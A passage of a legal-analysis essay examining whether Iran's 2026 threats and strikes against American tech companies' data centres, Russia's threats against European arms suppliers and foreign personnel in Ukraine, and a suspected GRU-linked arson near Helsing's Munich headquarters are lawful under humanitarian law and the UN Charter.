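Iran also needed a legal right to use force in the Emirates and Bahrain. Even if it had a right of self-defence against the United States, and against the Gulf bases that Redaelli and Bultrini would allow it to strike, nobody has shown that a commercial data centre was as indispensable to the attacks on Iran as those bases were.

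On 11 March a news agency linked to the Guards published a list of offices, data centres and research sites belonging to American technology companies, calling them "Enemy Technology Infrastructure" (The Intercept, 2026). Iran's military command announced the same day that "the scope of Iran's legitimate targets expands" as the war spread to infrastructure, according to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster. This was a threat phrased in legal terms, and an adversary's decision to attack more kinds of building does not make any of them a military objective.

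The Guards' statement of 31 March came closer to making an argument. It named 18 American companies, including Palantir, Google and Tesla, as "legitimate targets" and called them the "main element in designing and tracking assassination targets". A person who chooses targets can lose protection from attack. But protection depends on what a particular engineer or building is doing, and the Guards accused whole companies. They also told employees to leave at once and residents within a kilometre to take shelter. Humanitarian law often requires such warnings, but a warning does not make an unlawful attack lawful, and employees who stay are still civilians.

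Iran's strategy explains its choice of targets better than law does. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, links the strikes to Iran's aim of restoring deterrence by harming the United States and its Gulf allies.

SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, cites reports that American and Israeli forces struck data centres too, hitting at least two in Tehran, one reportedly linked to the Guards. The group thinks data centres should never be lawful targets, but present law does not go that far. The same two conditions apply to the centres in Tehran.

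### Russia's threats against suppliers

On 30 September 2026, Maria Zakharova, spokeswoman for Russia's foreign ministry, said that European factories making arms for Ukraine were "potential military targets for Russia". She added that European countries were "directly involved in the conflict in Ukraine", according to *Russia threatens European arms factories supplying Ukraine, says they are 'not safe'* (Zadorozhnyy, 2026).

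If Russia and Germany were at war, a German drone factory would probably be a military objective. That is the only part of the statement with a sound legal basis. Even if direct involvement made Germany a party, Russia could not lawfully bomb the factory without an armed attack by Germany, and Germany is helping the victim of Russia's own attack.

Zakharova's statement may itself have been unlawful. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that declaring a readiness to use force is a threat that Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits if the use of force would be unlawful. Her word "potential" leaves some doubt about how ready Russia was.

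Zakharova's statement of 20 November was more careful. The European Union had extended the mandate of its military assistance mission, which would now station some staff in Ukraine. She said that foreigners in Ukraine who took any part in planning and carrying out its combat operations were "lawful military targets", as RIA Novosti's *Захарова назвала помогающих Украине воевать законными военными целями* (2026) quotes her in Russian.

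Unlike the threat to factories, this threat concerns people in a country where a war is already under way, and whether attacking them is lawful depends on what they do. Foreign officers who plan particular strikes with Ukrainian commanders are taking part in hostilities, and humanitarian law does not protect them from attack while they do so. The same applies to a civilian engineer who sets search areas for drones from an office in Kyiv. But "any participation" is too broad if it includes instructors who teach soldiers to maintain drones, because general training is not direct participation, although the instructors could still die in a lawful attack on the barracks where they teach.

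Even the narrow version of the claim is only about whom Russia may target under humanitarian law. The UN Charter still prohibits Russia's war, and a deliberate strike on another state's troops in Ukraine could be an armed attack on that state, which could then lawfully defend itself.

### The fire in Munich

Russia has not publicly threatened the German drone maker Helsing by name, but on the night of 2 September 2026 people in a passing car threw incendiary devices at a building site near the Munich headquarters of Helsing and another defence company, Rohde & Schwarz. The Insider's *Bulgarians detained over Munich arson were part of GRU-linked group* (2026) notes that Helsing supplies drones to Ukraine's forces. The fire injured nobody, and police detained two suspects.

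On 25 September the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, citing security sources, reported that investigators suspected Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, had recruited them. The German government had not formally accused Russia of the Munich attack. On 1 September it had accused Russia over drones found at Leipzig airport in August, according to Meduza's *German investigators suspect Russian military intelligence organized an arson attack* (2026). The drones, at least one of which carried explosives, were near a Ukrainian cargo plane loaded with ammunition. Moscow denies involvement. On 29 September Estonia accused Russian intelligence of an arson attack on a defence contractor's building in Tallinn.

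Russia has made no legal claim about the Munich arson. If the GRU instructed the attackers, the arson counts as Russia's conduct, and none of the usual justifications applies. Countermeasures may not involve force, and before taking them a state must normally call on the other side to stop its wrongdoing, which it cannot do while hiding its role. Self-defence fails for the same reasons as it does for the threatened factories.

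A small fire on a building site is far too small to be an armed attack, so Germany could not lawfully have answered it with force either. Its announced response to the Leipzig drones was diplomatic, and included closing the Russian consulate in Bonn. But in 1986 the International Court of Justice considered whether several small raids might amount to an armed attack "singly or collectively". If investigators could trace the fires and the airport drones to one Russian campaign, Germany or Estonia could argue that they should be assessed together. They would need much firmer proof of Russia's role than the public evidence from Munich.
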